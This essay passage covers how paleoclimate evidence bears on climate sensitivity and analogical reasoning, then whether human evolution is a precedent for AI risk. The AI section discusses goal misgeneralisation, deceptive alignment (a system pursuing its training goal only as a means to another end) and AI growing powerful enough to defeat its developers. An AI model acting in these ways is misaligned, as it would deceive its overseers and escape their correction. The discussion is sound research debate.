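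Vezér distinguishes two benefits of several independent lines of evidence. One is strength, since different methods would be unlikely to lead to the same false conclusion. The other is security, since the other methods can still support the conclusion if one fails.

His main example is the claim that recent decades have been the warmest in the Northern Hemisphere for at least 400 years. Tree rings support it, but researchers calibrate them on years when people may already have been changing how trees grow, and some tree-ring records have diverged from thermometers. Temperatures in deep boreholes, which record surface warming as it slowly spreads downwards, indicate that the hemisphere warmed by about 1 °C between 1500 and 2000. The lengths of mountain glaciers indicate similar warming. Neither depends on tree growth, so the claim would still have support if the tree rings proved misleading.

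Vezér's example covers at most the last 2,000 years, and climate sensitivity is a harder case. Estimating it from a shell takes several steps, and a serious error in any of them can spoil the result. Confidence therefore has to come from having several estimates. The glacial and Pliocene estimates use different kinds of evidence for carbon dioxide levels, so an error in ancient seawater chemistry would affect only the Pliocene estimate. But both use the same atmosphere models, so they are not fully independent.

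Watkins argues that paleoclimatologists preserve independence partly through a lack of standardization. They usually calibrate each proxy against instrumental records, not against other proxies. If they adjusted tree rings to match sediments, later agreement between the two would mean little, and errors could pass from one to the other. They also tend to plot different reconstructions side by side instead of averaging them. Watkins doesn't claim that these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, or that researchers work this way on purpose.

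The argument is convincing for calibration, because comparing boron results with ice cores is a real test only if nobody tunes the boron method to match. But records that are kept separate aren't necessarily independent. Watkins describes an IPCC graph with two separate temperature curves for the last 60 million years, both of which rely on oxygen isotopes in cores from the same drilling programmes.

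Poor documentation can also hide a shared assumption. Watkins examined a public database of paleoclimate records run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Only 6 of 17 datasets that used magnesium in the shells of bottom-dwelling foraminifera, and 8 of 23 that used strontium in corals, listed their calibration formula. She suggests that such gaps usefully discourage people from combining data whose errors they don't understand. But they make it hard to check whether two records depend on the same formula.

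Data assimilation merges many proxies with simulations, which goes against the habit that Watkins describes. It produces a complete map, which pattern corrections require, but the proxies in it can no longer serve as separate checks on one another. Researchers can recover some of that independence by leaving out some of the evidence and comparing it with the finished map, as Tierney and colleagues did with pollen, leaves and soil minerals for the PETM.

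### Combining the evidence and taking some away

Sherwood and colleagues combine the lines of evidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities. For each possible sensitivity S, they calculate the *likelihood* L, which measures how well that value would account for a given body of evidence. They then multiply:

P(S) after = constant × P(S) before × L(processes) × L(thermometers) × L(cold climates) × L(warm climates)

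The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(S) before is the starting assumption, which in the main calculation treats all strengths of each feedback as equally likely.

Multiplying scores can combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. If the best-fitting sensitivity scores 1, a sensitivity of 6 °C scores about 0.35 on the glacial evidence and 0.4 on the Pliocene evidence. Neither score is low enough to rule out 6 °C, but their product is 0.14. If a single mistake caused both low scores, multiplying them would count the same evidence twice, and the combined score should be closer to 0.4.

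For this reason among others, Sherwood and colleagues left the PETM out of their main estimate. Its proxies resemble those for the Pliocene and probably share some of their errors. The researchers also had little basis for judging how much the feedbacks differed in such a hot world. In a test that assumed an 80 percent correlation between the errors for the two periods, adding the PETM lowered the Pliocene estimate slightly and made very high values a little less likely.

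They also repeated the main calculation with some of the evidence removed. These results use their original 2020 inputs, which predate the warmer estimates of Pliocene temperature and the newer pattern corrections.

| Evidence used | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Without cold past climates | 3.2 °C | 2.6–4.1 °C | 2.3–5.1 °C |
| Without warm past climates | 3.1 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.2–5.1 °C |
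| Without any past climates | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |
| Without thermometers | 2.9 °C | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without physical processes | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |

Evidence from past climates mainly constrains the upper limit. Removing all of it raises the top of the 90 percent range from 4.7 to 6.4 °C but barely changes the bottom. Removing only the cold or only the warm climates raises the top to 5.1 °C, so each can partly replace the other. Removing the thermometer record instead lowers the bottom of the range and leaves the top almost unchanged.

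Past climates alone can't set a precise upper limit on climate sensitivity. The cold and warm periods together suggest a range of roughly 1.5 to 5 °C. Even with the thermometer record added, the upper limit depends on the starting assumption. Treating all values as equally likely at the start, and leaving out evidence from physical processes, extends the 90 percent range to 6.9 °C. When Sherwood and colleagues included all the evidence, the 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C under every test they considered plausible.

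Evidence from past climates also provides some protection against unknown feedbacks. The real climate of the ice age or the Pliocene included any such feedbacks, whereas an estimate built up from known processes leaves them out. Sherwood and colleagues argue that a large unknown cloud feedback would have shown up in past climates or in the thermometer record, unless another unexpected effect happened to cancel it.

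### Which conclusions need a climate model

How much a conclusion depends on climate models varies greatly.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Need for climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide is higher now than at any time in the 800,000-year ice record | Gas measurements; a model of compacting snow for the dates | None |
| Land at low and middle latitudes cooled by about 5.8 °C in the last ice age | How noble gases dissolve in water | None |
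| The Pliocene sea surface was about 3 °C warmer | Calibration of proxies; averaging over scattered sites | None |
| The whole planet was about 4 °C warmer in the Pliocene | Proxies, with simulations to fill the gaps | Substantial |
| A sensitivity of 1 °C is very unlikely | Glacial cooling; radiation physics; rough forcing from ice | Limited |
| A sensitivity of 6 °C is unlikely | The same, plus forcing from vegetation and dust | Moderate |
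| The sensitivity is about 2.8 °C, with a 90 percent limit of 4.0 °C | All the lines of evidence, with pattern corrections | Heavy |

Paleoclimate evidence therefore depends least on models when it is used to rule out a very low climate sensitivity. It gives good evidence there, but it is least needed because the thermometer record already rules out such values. It contributes most to the upper limit on sensitivity, where a rough bound needs only moderate help from models but a precise one needs a great deal. The recent reduction of that limit from 5.2 to 4.0 °C came entirely from pattern corrections, so it is only as reliable as the atmosphere models and maps of ancient seas used to make them.

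## When a past case is evidence about a future one

Researchers need an argument by analogy to apply what they learn about an ancient climate to the future, however well they measure it. They find how strongly the planet responded to carbon dioxide in the Pliocene and infer that it will respond in much the same way again. Nobody can check that inference until the warming has happened, but philosophers and climate scientists have worked out ways to judge it in advance.

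### Why resemblance is not enough

Overall similarity is a poor guide to whether one case is evidence about another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. Most theories of analogy nevertheless rely on some version of counting similarities. One of the encyclopedia's examples comes from a 1993 argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but life was more likely then. Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold, so finding the same cold on Mars doesn't strengthen the case for life there.

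The Last Interglacial can mislead in the same way. It had modern continents and was only about 1 °C warmer than the pre-industrial world, so it looks far more like the present than the PETM does. But stronger northern summer sunshine caused most of its warmth, so it provides much less evidence about how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better test in 2010. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the result in the known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. The second condition fails if there is a *critical disanalogy*, which is a difference in something the connection depends on, but other differences don't matter, even striking ones.

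Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this suggestion, we need to know why the first result is true. A rectangle with sides a and b has area ab, and fixing its perimeter fixes a + b. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. With a sum of 10, for example, 5 × 5 is 25 and 6 × 4 is 24.

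A box with sides a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca. These add up to half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is the square of the volume:

ab × bc × ca = (abc)²

Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the best box has three equal face areas, which makes it a cube. The extra dimension was an obvious difference, but it did not affect the step the proof depended on.

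The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test for analogies will work. Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that Norton would instead ask which local fact supports each analogy. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and concluded that the Moon had mountains. The fact supporting his inference is that light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. One objection, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this approach gives little help when nobody is sure what the supporting fact is, or when that fact is itself in question.

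Climate sensitivity includes both kinds of case. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared in any era, which is the kind of fact Norton requires, but this is so well established that researchers hardly need ancient climates to support it. They have no such rule for clouds, so evidence from the past is most useful there, although the analogy is also hardest to justify.

Climate models can help show which differences are critical. A 2020 review by Tierney and colleagues describes simulations of the early Eocene with a model called CESM1.2. With Eocene continents, no ice sheets and 285 ppm of carbon dioxide, doubling the carbon dioxide caused about as much warming as it did with pre-industrial geography. When the simulations started from higher carbon dioxide levels, a doubling caused more than 6 °C of warming. In this model, then, the hot starting climate is a critical difference, while the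 ancient geography is harmless. But the result depends on how the model simulates low clouds.

### Whether any period is a satisfactory analogue

In 1990 the climate scientist Thomas Crowley concluded in the *Journal of Climate* that no geological period is a satisfactory analogue for greenhouse warming.

Two decades later, *Are there pre-Quaternary geological analogues for a future greenhouse warming?* (Haywood, Ridgwell and colleagues, 2011) used a model of the ocean and atmosphere to examine the most likely candidates from the last 100 million years. These were the middle and late Cretaceous, the PETM, the early Eocene, and warm intervals in the Miocene and the Pliocene. None was a direct analogue. Either the climate had settled under a long-lasting level of carbon dioxide, whereas people are raising the level continuously, or the climate's sensitivity to the gas was different.

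This need not conflict with Burke and colleagues' finding that an intermediate emissions scenario leads to a Pliocene-like climate, because the two studies used different criteria for resemblance. *A framework for assessing paleoclimate analogy* (Oldeman, Burton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes analogies of forcing (such as the carbon dioxide level), response (such as surface temperature) and process (such as the melting of an ice sheet). Burke and colleagues compared responses. Haywood and colleagues also required the forcing to develop in the same way and the climate to be equally sensitive to it.

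Oldeman and colleagues want researchers to state the purpose of an analogy before they look for one, and to finish by reporting its limits as well as its potential. They complain that many published comparisons never define what would count as an analogy. That complaint is fair for the Pliocene, which people often call the closest analogue without saying for what purpose.

### Thresholds and partial analogues

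The philosopher of science Wilson argues that, even if no past climate is a good match, relying on models fitted to modern measurements fails for many important questions. Wilson calls this the *threshold problem*: parts of the climate system may soon cross thresholds beyond which they behave differently, and measurements from the nineteenth century onwards don't include those crossings.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ice sheet shrinks by 2 percent for each degree of warming up to 3 °C, and then collapses. Models with and without the collapse would both fit the measurements from the first degree of warming perfectly, so more accurate measurements over that range wouldn't help to choose between them.

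Valdes raised the same worry about climate models in *Built for stability* (2011). He wrote that the best models of the time were largely untested against real cases of abrupt change, and called it "a huge leap of faith" to expect them to give reliable warning of a sudden catastrophe.

Wilson's solution is to use *partial analogues*, past episodes that match the future in one process but may differ in almost everything else. Researchers can then build what they learn about that process into a model of the modern climate. Wilson requires less similarity between past and future than Crowley did, but researchers have to choose each episode more carefully, since an episode that is a good guide to one process may be useless for another.

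The Pliocene is a partial analogue for the loss of polar ice. Tierney and colleagues cite a reconstruction in which the Pliocene sea stood about 17 metres higher than today, which implies the loss of nearly all the ice in Greenland and West Antarctica and some in East Antarctica. One feared threshold is marine ice-cliff instability, in which a floating ice shelf breaks up and the tall ice cliffs behind it collapse rapidly. This could raise the sea substantially by 2100, but models can produce a loss like the Pliocene's without it.

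The test is informative but not decisive. Simulated sea levels vary widely depending on how each model treats ice stability, and other estimates of the Pliocene sea level exceed 20 metres, which would leave more melting to explain. The test also covers only the total amount of ice lost, while the danger this century depends on the rate of loss.

The climate may depend on its own history. Currie points out in *Paleo-Climate & Future-Climate* that if small differences in the starting state lead to very different outcomes, the past may be no guide to the future at all. Currie treats this as a question for research, and expects some features of the climate to be more sensitive to their history than others. Ice sheets are clearly sensitive, because they need a colder climate to form than to persist. Global average temperature seems less sensitive, because the energy balance pulls it back towards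 the same level after a disturbance. This is one reason to trust ancient climates more as evidence about global warming than about the fate of a particular ice sheet.

### Models that nobody can adjust

Geologists usually reason from the present to the past. For example, they explain old sandstone by watching how rivers lay down sand today. Watkins observes that paleoclimate analogues reverse this direction, and suggests counting them as a type of climate model. Unlike a computer simulation or a laboratory scale model, such a model is natural and full-sized, and nobody can manipulate it.

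The Pliocene's planetary scale is an advantage because the real planet contained every process that affects climate, while a simulation contains only those its programmers put in. But researchers can't run the Pliocene again with the West Antarctic ice sheet left in place.

The Pliocene energy budget shows why this matters. Greenhouse gases contributed about 2.2 W/m² and changes in land and ice about 1.7, and the planet warmed by 4.1 °C. If a is the warming per W/m² from the gases and b the warming per W/m² from land and ice, then:

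2.2a + 1.7b = 4.1

Many pairs of values for a and b fit the Pliocene data. If both kinds of forcing are equally effective, a and b are both 1.05. If a is only 0.75, b is 1.44. The first pair gives a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C and the second gives 3.0 °C. The Pliocene data alone can't show which is right.

An experimenter would hold the ice sheets fixed and change only the carbon dioxide. Climate scientists can instead make that change in a simulation, as Cooper and colleagues did for the pattern effect, but this makes the result depend on models again. Or they can look for another episode with a different mixture of causes. The PETM had no ice sheets, so it almost isolates the effect of carbon dioxide, but the world was then so hot that *a* itself may have been larger. Each new case removes one difficulty and may add another, so researchers need several cases that differ in different ways.

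### What surviving traces can establish

Past episodes are useful only if enough evidence of them survives. In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, Currie describes how present features depend on past events through processes that scientists understand. Ice-age glaciers carved the valleys of Milford Sound in New Zealand below sea level, and the sea later flooded them. The landscape would look different if the glaciers had behaved differently, so its shape is evidence of what they did.

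The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks historical scientists look for a "smoking gun", a trace that discriminates between the explanations still in contention. The isotope shift at the start of the PETM is a good example. Warming alone would not have lowered the share of carbon-13 throughout the ocean by so much, so a great deal of carbon must have entered from somewhere. But the shift is not a smoking gun when the competing explanations are a small release of methane and a large release of volcanic gas, because either could have produced it.

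Another philosopher, Derek Turner, is more pessimistic. Scientists can't experiment on the past, and what they know about erosion and decay often gives them reason to think the decisive evidence no longer exists. This is true of some questions about ancient climates. Cloud cover has no proxy, and acidic seawater during the PETM dissolved many of the shells that would have shown how quickly it began.

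Currie replies that scientists can also learn from how past events constrain one another. Earth may have frozen over about 590 million years ago (the snowball Earth hypothesis). Some 50 million years later, complex animals diversified rapidly. Their ancestors must have survived the cold, which gives researchers evidence, independent of the glacial rocks, that the freeze was incomplete.

Hansen's group reasoned this way when it doubted the CLIMAP map of ice-age seas because the map didn't fit the planet's energy balance. Such checks can show that two claims conflict, but not, by themselves, which one is wrong.

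### Six conditions

The following conditions combine Bartha's account of analogy with the arguments above about thresholds, natural models and traces. No one author sets out all of them.

1. The same mechanism operates in the past case and the future one. Bartha's ban on critical disanalogies requires this.
2. Researchers can measure both the cause and its effect. Without the size of the cause, a large effect could mean a strong response or a strong push.
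3. The evidence doesn't presuppose the theory under test. Currie calls this "vertical independence": the theory that researchers use to reconstruct the past should be separate from the theories behind the climate simulations they want to check.
4. There are several cases under varied conditions, to make up for the experiments that nobody can run.
5. Researchers can correct for the known differences. Partial analogues depend on this, since they differ from the future in so many ways.
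6. No filter hides some of the outcomes. If certain events leave no trace, the ones that do are a biased sample.

The first condition matters most. If the past and future cases have different mechanisms, measuring the past one more precisely won't make it better evidence about the future one. If the second or fifth condition is only partly met, the problem is less serious, because researchers can widen the error range to allow for it. Failing the third or sixth is more dangerous than it looks, because it can produce a narrow error range that misses the true value.

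Currie doesn't treat the third condition as absolute. When a reconstruction has to rely on current climate theory, the loss of independence may be worth accepting for a more stable picture of the past. Data assimilation involves this trade-off.

Some filters are hard to notice, such as the wide spacing of ancient data points, which makes past changes look slow. Watkins compares this to measuring a coastline with a long ruler, which skips the small inlets. Brief bursts of warming could have been common without appearing in the record.

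A more unusual filter affects all of Earth's history. If warming had ever run away and ended complex life, nobody would be here to study it. Because of this *observer selection effect*, Earth's long survival is only weak evidence that such a disaster was always unlikely. The effect does little to bias estimates of whether climate sensitivity is 2 or 5 °C, because people could have evolved and studied the rocks in either case.

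### How the three climates score

The table rates the three main episodes as evidence about climate sensitivity today. The ratings are judgements and would change if the episodes were used for a different purpose.

| Condition | Last Glacial Maximum | Pliocene | PETM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Mostly: same radiation physics, but feedbacks may differ in the cold | Mostly: only a few degrees warmer than pre-industrial | Partly: feedbacks may be stronger in a hot world |
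| Cause and effect measurable | Mostly: gases come from ice cores, but dust is uncertain | Partly: carbon dioxide is in dispute | Partly: the warming is well known, the rise in carbon dioxide is not |
| Evidence independent of the theory | Mostly: gases and some temperatures need no climate model | Partly: the warming pattern leans heavily on models | Partly: carbon dioxide depends on modelled ocean chemistry |
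| Several varied cases | Mostly: several ice ages, though much alike | Poorly: one warm interval | Partly: a smaller event followed two million years later |
| Differences correctable | Partly: large ice and dust forcings | Partly: the size of the pattern correction is uncertain | Partly: no ice to correct for, but a very different starting climate |
| No hidden outcomes | Mostly: continuous records from many places | Partly: few records from the Southern Ocean | Partly: the record of the onset is damaged |

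No episode fully meets even one condition. The Last Glacial Maximum comes closest overall, mainly because the ice preserved samples of its air. But greenhouse gases supplied only 37 percent of the forcing, and the rest of the forcing is much less certain. Studying a second ice age gives some protection against a mistake about the first. Hansen and colleagues' two glacial estimates, 4.8 and 5.4 °C, are close, but they use similar assumptions about forcing, so comparing them can't reveal an error in those assumptions.

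The Pliocene meets the most important condition but does poorly on several others, so being the closest match doesn't make it the best evidence. The estimate of climate sensitivity drawn from it depends heavily on its carbon dioxide level, which is disputed, and there is no second period like it to check the estimate against.

Researchers have the fewest influences on temperature other than carbon dioxide to subtract when they study the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM). But even if they settled how much carbon dioxide rose, they would learn how strongly it warmed a planet that was already hot. To apply that result to the present, they would need to know how feedbacks change with temperature, which is one of the things they hope to learn from the PETM.

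These faults would matter more if all three climates shared them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Currie and Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, both stress combining moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence. The three climates can support one another in this way because many of their likely errors are separate, although a fault in how models represent clouds could affect how researchers interpret all of them.

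The ratings would be lower for a forecast of how quickly the planet will warm. The Last Glacial Maximum and the Pliocene are useful for estimating climate sensitivity because their climates were nearly steady, but that also means they provide little evidence about the speed of warming. The PETM began with a rapid release of carbon, but the record of its first few centuries is poor.

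## Human evolution as a precedent for advanced AI

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without people's help, and writers on the dangers of AI cite it more often than any other precedent. They argue that AI systems may not pursue what developers train them to pursue, just as people don't pursue what selection favoured. They also argue that AI's abilities may rise abruptly, as human abilities did after a long stretch of slow selection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined the two arguments in a 2022 essay, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) quotes. He called the combination a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

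### The goals argument

Developers train AI models rather than writing their goals line by line. A neural network can contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure called *gradient descent* repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the network's score on a training task. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the resulting network is itself an *optimizer*, meaning that it searches through possible plans for those that rate highly by some internal standard. A bottle cap holds water well but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. If a network does search through plans, developers have chosen the score used to train it but not the standard it uses to pick them.

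Human evolution serves as the paper's illustration. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry.
2. It produced human brains, which choose among plans according to goals of their own.
3. Those goals are not fitness. Some people decide to have no children, for example.
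4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in whatever respects caused this mismatch.
5. So a trained AI may pursue something other than its training goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with human evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it won't stand up to intense scrutiny. Their main argument is that training can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and every door is red, it will earn full reward whether it seeks doors or red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent that seeks doors would go to the door, while one that seeks red things would go to the chair.

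Eliezer Yudkowsky had been using the human case for years by then. His early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. The brain therefore had no such concept for selection to attach a desire to, and people instead evolved desires for things that correlated with fitness, such as food and sex.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares illustrated it with food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste no longer did. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), recounts the book's point that someone who knew only how selection works would have had great trouble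 foreseeing ice cream, or sex with contraception.

The book reaches a much stronger conclusion than the 2019 paper, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however developers train it. Soares had earlier separated two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He treats it as fairly obvious that people don't pursue fitness. The more controversial claim is that an AI would bring about a bad future if it cared about human good only the way people care about fitness. To support the first claim, he imagines someone offering to kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A person who wanted fitness above all else would eagerly accept.

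### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the first premise. Imagine a breeder with 100 moths who likes light ones. Colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant: 36 moths carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest breed, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the dark ones, and each contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The fitness of each variant is its number of copies afterwards divided by its number before:

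Light: 5,400/120 = 45

Dark: 2,600/80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading, arguing that fitness, under each of four major definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot in industrial England favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones again.

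On this view, people still have the desires that selection gave them, including desires to have sex, to have children and to care for children. Sotala concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI trained on one constant target would keep pursuing that target.

A commenter on the essay disputes the moth example. A breeder's preference for a colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild, colour changes because one colour helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any colour is. The set of favoured traits can also shift in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and reward, so such shifts don't distinguish evolution from it. For example, while the Go program AlphaGo was learning, a tactic that beat weak opponents might have earned reward early on and stopped earning it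 once the opponents had learned to defend against it.

Sotala answers that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout its training, which could shape the network directly towards winning positions. Selection never shaped human minds so directly. This seems right, but the dispute is then about the fourth premise rather than the first, because the difference is in how training acts on a mind.

The exchange also revealed two versions of the conclusion. Sotala accepts the weak version, in which a drive that produced good results in one setting may produce different results in another, and the purpose behind the training does nothing to prevent that. Sotala rejects the strong version, in which the human record shows that the results will usually be drastically different. The commenter thinks the weak version is enough reason to worry. It shows that the danger exists, but not how large it is.

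### Whether training resembles natural selection

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, makes fun of how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. One character promises empirical evidence that AI will be hard to control but brings up human evolution, when the other had expected evidence about AI.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that human evolution resembles AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behavior. Selection is therefore more like tuning a procedure that then trains a network, and surprises are to be expected from such a process. The paper suggests that a child's upbringing is a closer parallel, since someone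 who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each brain starts learning afresh at birth, so modern and ancient people are the products of separate training runs on different experiences. The difference in their behaviour therefore isn't an example of a system trained in one environment and then moved to another, which the analogy requires.

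Both objections considerably weaken the inference from evolution, but they don't apply to the case of the red doors. Finer control of the parameters doesn't help there, because a system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well, so gradient descent doesn't favor one over the other. Upbringing is also not perfectly reliable, since children sometimes leave their parents' religion.

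Another difference is that ancestral humans lacked the concept of genetic fitness, as Yudkowsky remarked, and so couldn't have wanted it as such, whereas a language model learns most human concepts from text before developers begin to shape its conduct. Developers can then at least try to attach its goals to the right concept. The usual reply is that a system can understand a goal without having it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the training goal well and pursues it only as a means to some other end.

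Others use a different biological example. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, compares training with the work of animal breeders, who choose the traits they want and can see the results. AI developers can do more than breeders, since they can test a model in thousands of artificial situations and partly inspect its workings. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich address a different evolutionary argument, that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones. They doubt this will happen as long as intelligent planners do the selecting, but they agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

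Breeding is probably the better comparison for how developers choose among systems, but no breeder has had to produce an animal that would stay friendly after becoming more powerful than its owner. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the main difficulty, because developers can test a system only while it is too weak to defeat them, and the result has to hold afterwards. This is a version of the threshold problem in climate science. Barnett and colleagues reply that there need not be a sharp threshold. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through many such intermediate stages, in which people can find and correct faults.

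### Whether humans count as a failure

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. Humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. People have been reshaping the world for thousands of years in pursuit of their own goals, and the result has been excellent by the standard of gene copying. Cannell argues that if runaway intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, people should have found ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, and they haven't.

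A critic who writes as TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gene gives its carriers 5 percent more offspring than their neighbours but uses up so much food that a population of carriers has 20 percent fewer offspring than before. The gene still spreads to everyone, and the population shrinks. Judged by the relative spread of their genes, people who could raise six children and choose to raise one are failing. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species. TekhneMakre agreed, but held that most of it happens within a species.

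In their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre gave up the claim that people are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no aims to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selects strongly for one thing but produces a planner that seeks another, which was a good proxy for the first only under the old conditions. This is a better statement of the goals argument, because neither Sotala's point about targets nor Cannell's point about numbers refutes it.

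Cannell's optimistic reading of human evolution assumes many AI systems, none of them dominant. He attributes the human success to averaging over a large population, in which it does no harm if many individuals ignore reproduction. If a single AI suddenly took over the world, he says, the comparison would be with one medieval person who gained magical powers. He puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 percent.

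*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) also defends the human record by arguing that most people want a future containing people much like themselves, which amounts to wanting their genes to continue. It also argues that a stronger reproductive drive in the distant past would have left fewer humans alive in 2026, because other drives led to the advances that allowed the population to grow. That may well be true of the past, but it doesn't show what those other drives will lead people to do now that they have the technology.

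### Fertility as a test

The premise that people don't pursue reproductive fitness is one of the few parts of the argument that we can test with data. World fertility fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.3 in the early 2020s, while incomes rose and childhood became much safer. If people mainly wanted to spread their genes, they would have used the extra wealth to raise more children.

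Fitness depends on children who survive, and their number has fallen less than births have. In round figures, a fifth of children died young in the early 1960s and about one in 25 does now. Surviving children per woman still fell from four to 2.2, or 45 percent, compared with 54 percent for births. A commenter on Cannell's essay notes that 2.3 births per woman exceeds the 2.1 needed for a stable population, but many countries are well below 2.1. At a steady 1.5, each generation is about 71 percent the size of the one before, and after three generations the size is down to 36 percent of the original. Having fewer children and providing better for each can't raise fitness if the number of descendants keeps shrinking.

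It is less clear what the fall in fertility reveals about people's motives. Sotala cites anthropological evidence that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers have to carry their infants and get little work from older children, whereas farmers can put children to work and have more of them. Low fertility today might be an old, evolved response to conditions in which raising children is a heavy burden. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78 percent of those polled either had children or wanted them.

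This counts against the idea that people have acquired entirely new goals. But a forager who tried to raise every infant might have lost several, while most parents in a rich country could raise another child without endangering the rest. If raising fewer children now reduces the number of surviving descendants, a drive that once increased fitness no longer does, as the weak version of the goals argument claims.

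Sperm donation is a clearer test of motive, because it lets a man spread his genes with almost no effort or expense. In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre points out that very few men show much interest in it. Cannell replies that a few have gone to extraordinary lengths to father more children this way, some of them committing serious crimes. Those men seem to be pursuing something close to fitness, and their rarity supports the premise.

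Sixty years is also only two or three generations. Selection hasn't stopped, and recent findings suggest that culture can create new selective pressures, according to Project Syndicate's *Human Change We Can Believe In*. Groups that have more children will make up more of later generations, so fertility may recover. A recovery would show that selection can correct such a mismatch over centuries. It would give developers little evidence about whether they could correct one in an AI, and data on human births can't show whether training an AI resembles selection.

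### The speed argument

The argument about speed has its own premises:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors slowly, over millions of years.
2. Human abilities then shot up, too quickly for selection to have changed brains very much.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in whatever caused this jump.
4. So an AI's abilities may also shoot up, faster than its developers can respond.

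In a 2022 essay that Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky describes a human takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. He places the break between human behavior and genetic fitness later still, when people acquired contraception and much other technology in a quick burst. If AI followed this course, a system could behave well through most of its rise in capability, and tests along the way would be falsely reassuring.

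Pope accepts the jump and explains it by a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, whatever an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

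If only one part in 10,000 of this learning passes into the culture, that is still about 126,000 updates for every step of natural selection. The calculation treats an update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection. Nobody can check that assumption, but the difference is so large that the conclusion holds even with sizeable errors. On this account, humans advanced rapidly because culture preserved some of what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost.

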